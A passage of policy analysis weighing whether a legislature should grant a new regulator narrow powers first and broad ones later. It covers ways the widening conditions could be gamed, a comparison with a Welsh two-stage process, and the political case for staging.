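The conditions for widening are open to manipulation too. A regulator can meet every deadline by issuing weak rules. A developer that wants to keep the regulator's powers narrow could report two related break-ins as one incident. The panel would have to detect both tactics and also judge whether a rule under the first list could have addressed the danger. That judgment is partly a question of policy, and a company could challenge it in court. The Welsh process relied on a vote by members, and nobody could dispute that 53 had voted yes.

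A more basic objection is that the legislature doesn't need to start with the short list. It has already agreed the wording of the broad one and could put that into force on the first day with an expiry date. Starting with the short list protects companies if the regulator turns out to be bad, but the public has to live with the gaps until the broad one takes effect. The Welsh first stage lasted four years and had little influence on the second.

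One reason to grant powers in two stages is that a new regulator with few staff could not use broad powers well at first, and might attract the kind of backlash that the FTC suffered. But the legislature could address that by telling the regulator which rules to write first, without taking away its power to deal with an emergency. The stronger reason is political. Some members who would refuse to grant broad powers immediately might agree to grant them later on conditions they had helped to write, so a broad list that needs a trigger might pass when one that took effect immediately would not.
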